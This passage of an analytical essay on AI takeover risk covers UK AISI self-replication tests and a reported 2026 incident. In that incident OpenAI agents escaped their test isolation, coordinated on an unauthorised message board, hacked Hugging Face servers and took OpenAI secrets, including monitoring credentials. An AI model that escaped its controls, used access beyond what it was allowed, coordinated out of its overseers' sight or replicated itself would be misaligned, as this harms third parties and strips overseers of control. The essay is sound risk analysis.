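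The tasks cover four stages: getting a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies and maintain access. UK AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the whole sequence unnoticed.

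An AI model with a 60% chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time, if success at one stage didn't affect the next. With ten independent attempts, it would have a 75% chance of completing all four at least once. Whether it gets ten attempts depends on how quickly somebody notices the failures.

UK AISI tests the steps separately, in a closed environment and often with simulated versions of outside services, so it treats failure as more informative than success. A model that can't do the individual tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them.

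These results are more than a year old, and models have improved since. They support Karnofsky's assumption that copying could become possible, but they don't show how many copies could survive a determined search. A copy that ran for a week on a rented server would count as a successful replication, even though it could hardly hold out against the world's governments.

### The attack on Hugging Face

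In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models, with some safeguards reduced, when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

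According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), an investigation by the research organisation METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over six days. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to work out how to get past a hacking test.

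The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained access to 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible. The dates below come from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Cyber Daily, Axios and OpenAI's first public statement.

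| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | Earliest recorded action in the campaign |
| 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 | Agents find a weakness in a machine underlying OpenAI's test environment |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly acknowledges the incident |

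Cutting off access protected Hugging Face but didn't stop the agents, which were still active at OpenAI six days later. The independent review doesn't cover that later activity. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

The delay in identifying the source would matter in a larger conflict. In October 2025 RAND ran an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that working out who was behind the attack was a key need. A government that blamed a rival country could fight the wrong opponent while the AI system kept spreading.

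The incident lends some support to Karnofsky's argument, because large numbers of agents worked together through a channel that nobody had given them and attacked systems belonging to the company that was supposed to control them. But coordination within one set of tests is still far from coordination between AI systems all over the world. Unlike the patient rebels in his scenario, the agents also attacked early, and their victim noticed within days.

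Hugging Face and OpenAI contained this attack, but that is weak evidence about who would win a conflict over control. The agents were trying to get past a test, and an opponent that was trying to survive would put more effort into hiding and making backups. OpenAI could also stop the agents by ending its own evaluations, which they were running in, but it couldn't do that to copies on hardware somebody else controlled.

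Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that humans could remove a hostile AI system in a later war. Suppose also that they would contain an early incident like this one 95% of the time if they could win that war, and 90% of the time if they couldn't. Seeing the incident contained should then raise our estimate that humans could win the later war from 50% to only 51%. These figures are invented, but the update will be small if humans would usually contain an early incident even when they couldn't win the later war.

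As with wars, there is a selection problem, because we learn only about the attacks that somebody detects. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing, so OpenAI's case wasn't isolated. But we can't tell from known incidents how many agents got away unnoticed, or whether any did.

### What would count as a forecast of a standoff?

Vermeer mentions that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at between 0% and 10%. These estimates can't be turned into a chance of a standoff. Two forecasters who both put extinction at 5% could disagree completely about how likely a standoff is, because the remaining 95% also covers futures with no conflict, futures in which humans remove a hostile AI system, and futures in which humans survive under its rule.

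A useful forecast would need a date and a test that people could apply. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that, ten years after open conflict began, hostile AI systems were still running on computers that humans couldn't shut down, while humans still governed most countries. They should also estimate it for 50 years, because someone who expected the AI systems to keep growing might give a high probability for ten years and a very low one for 50.
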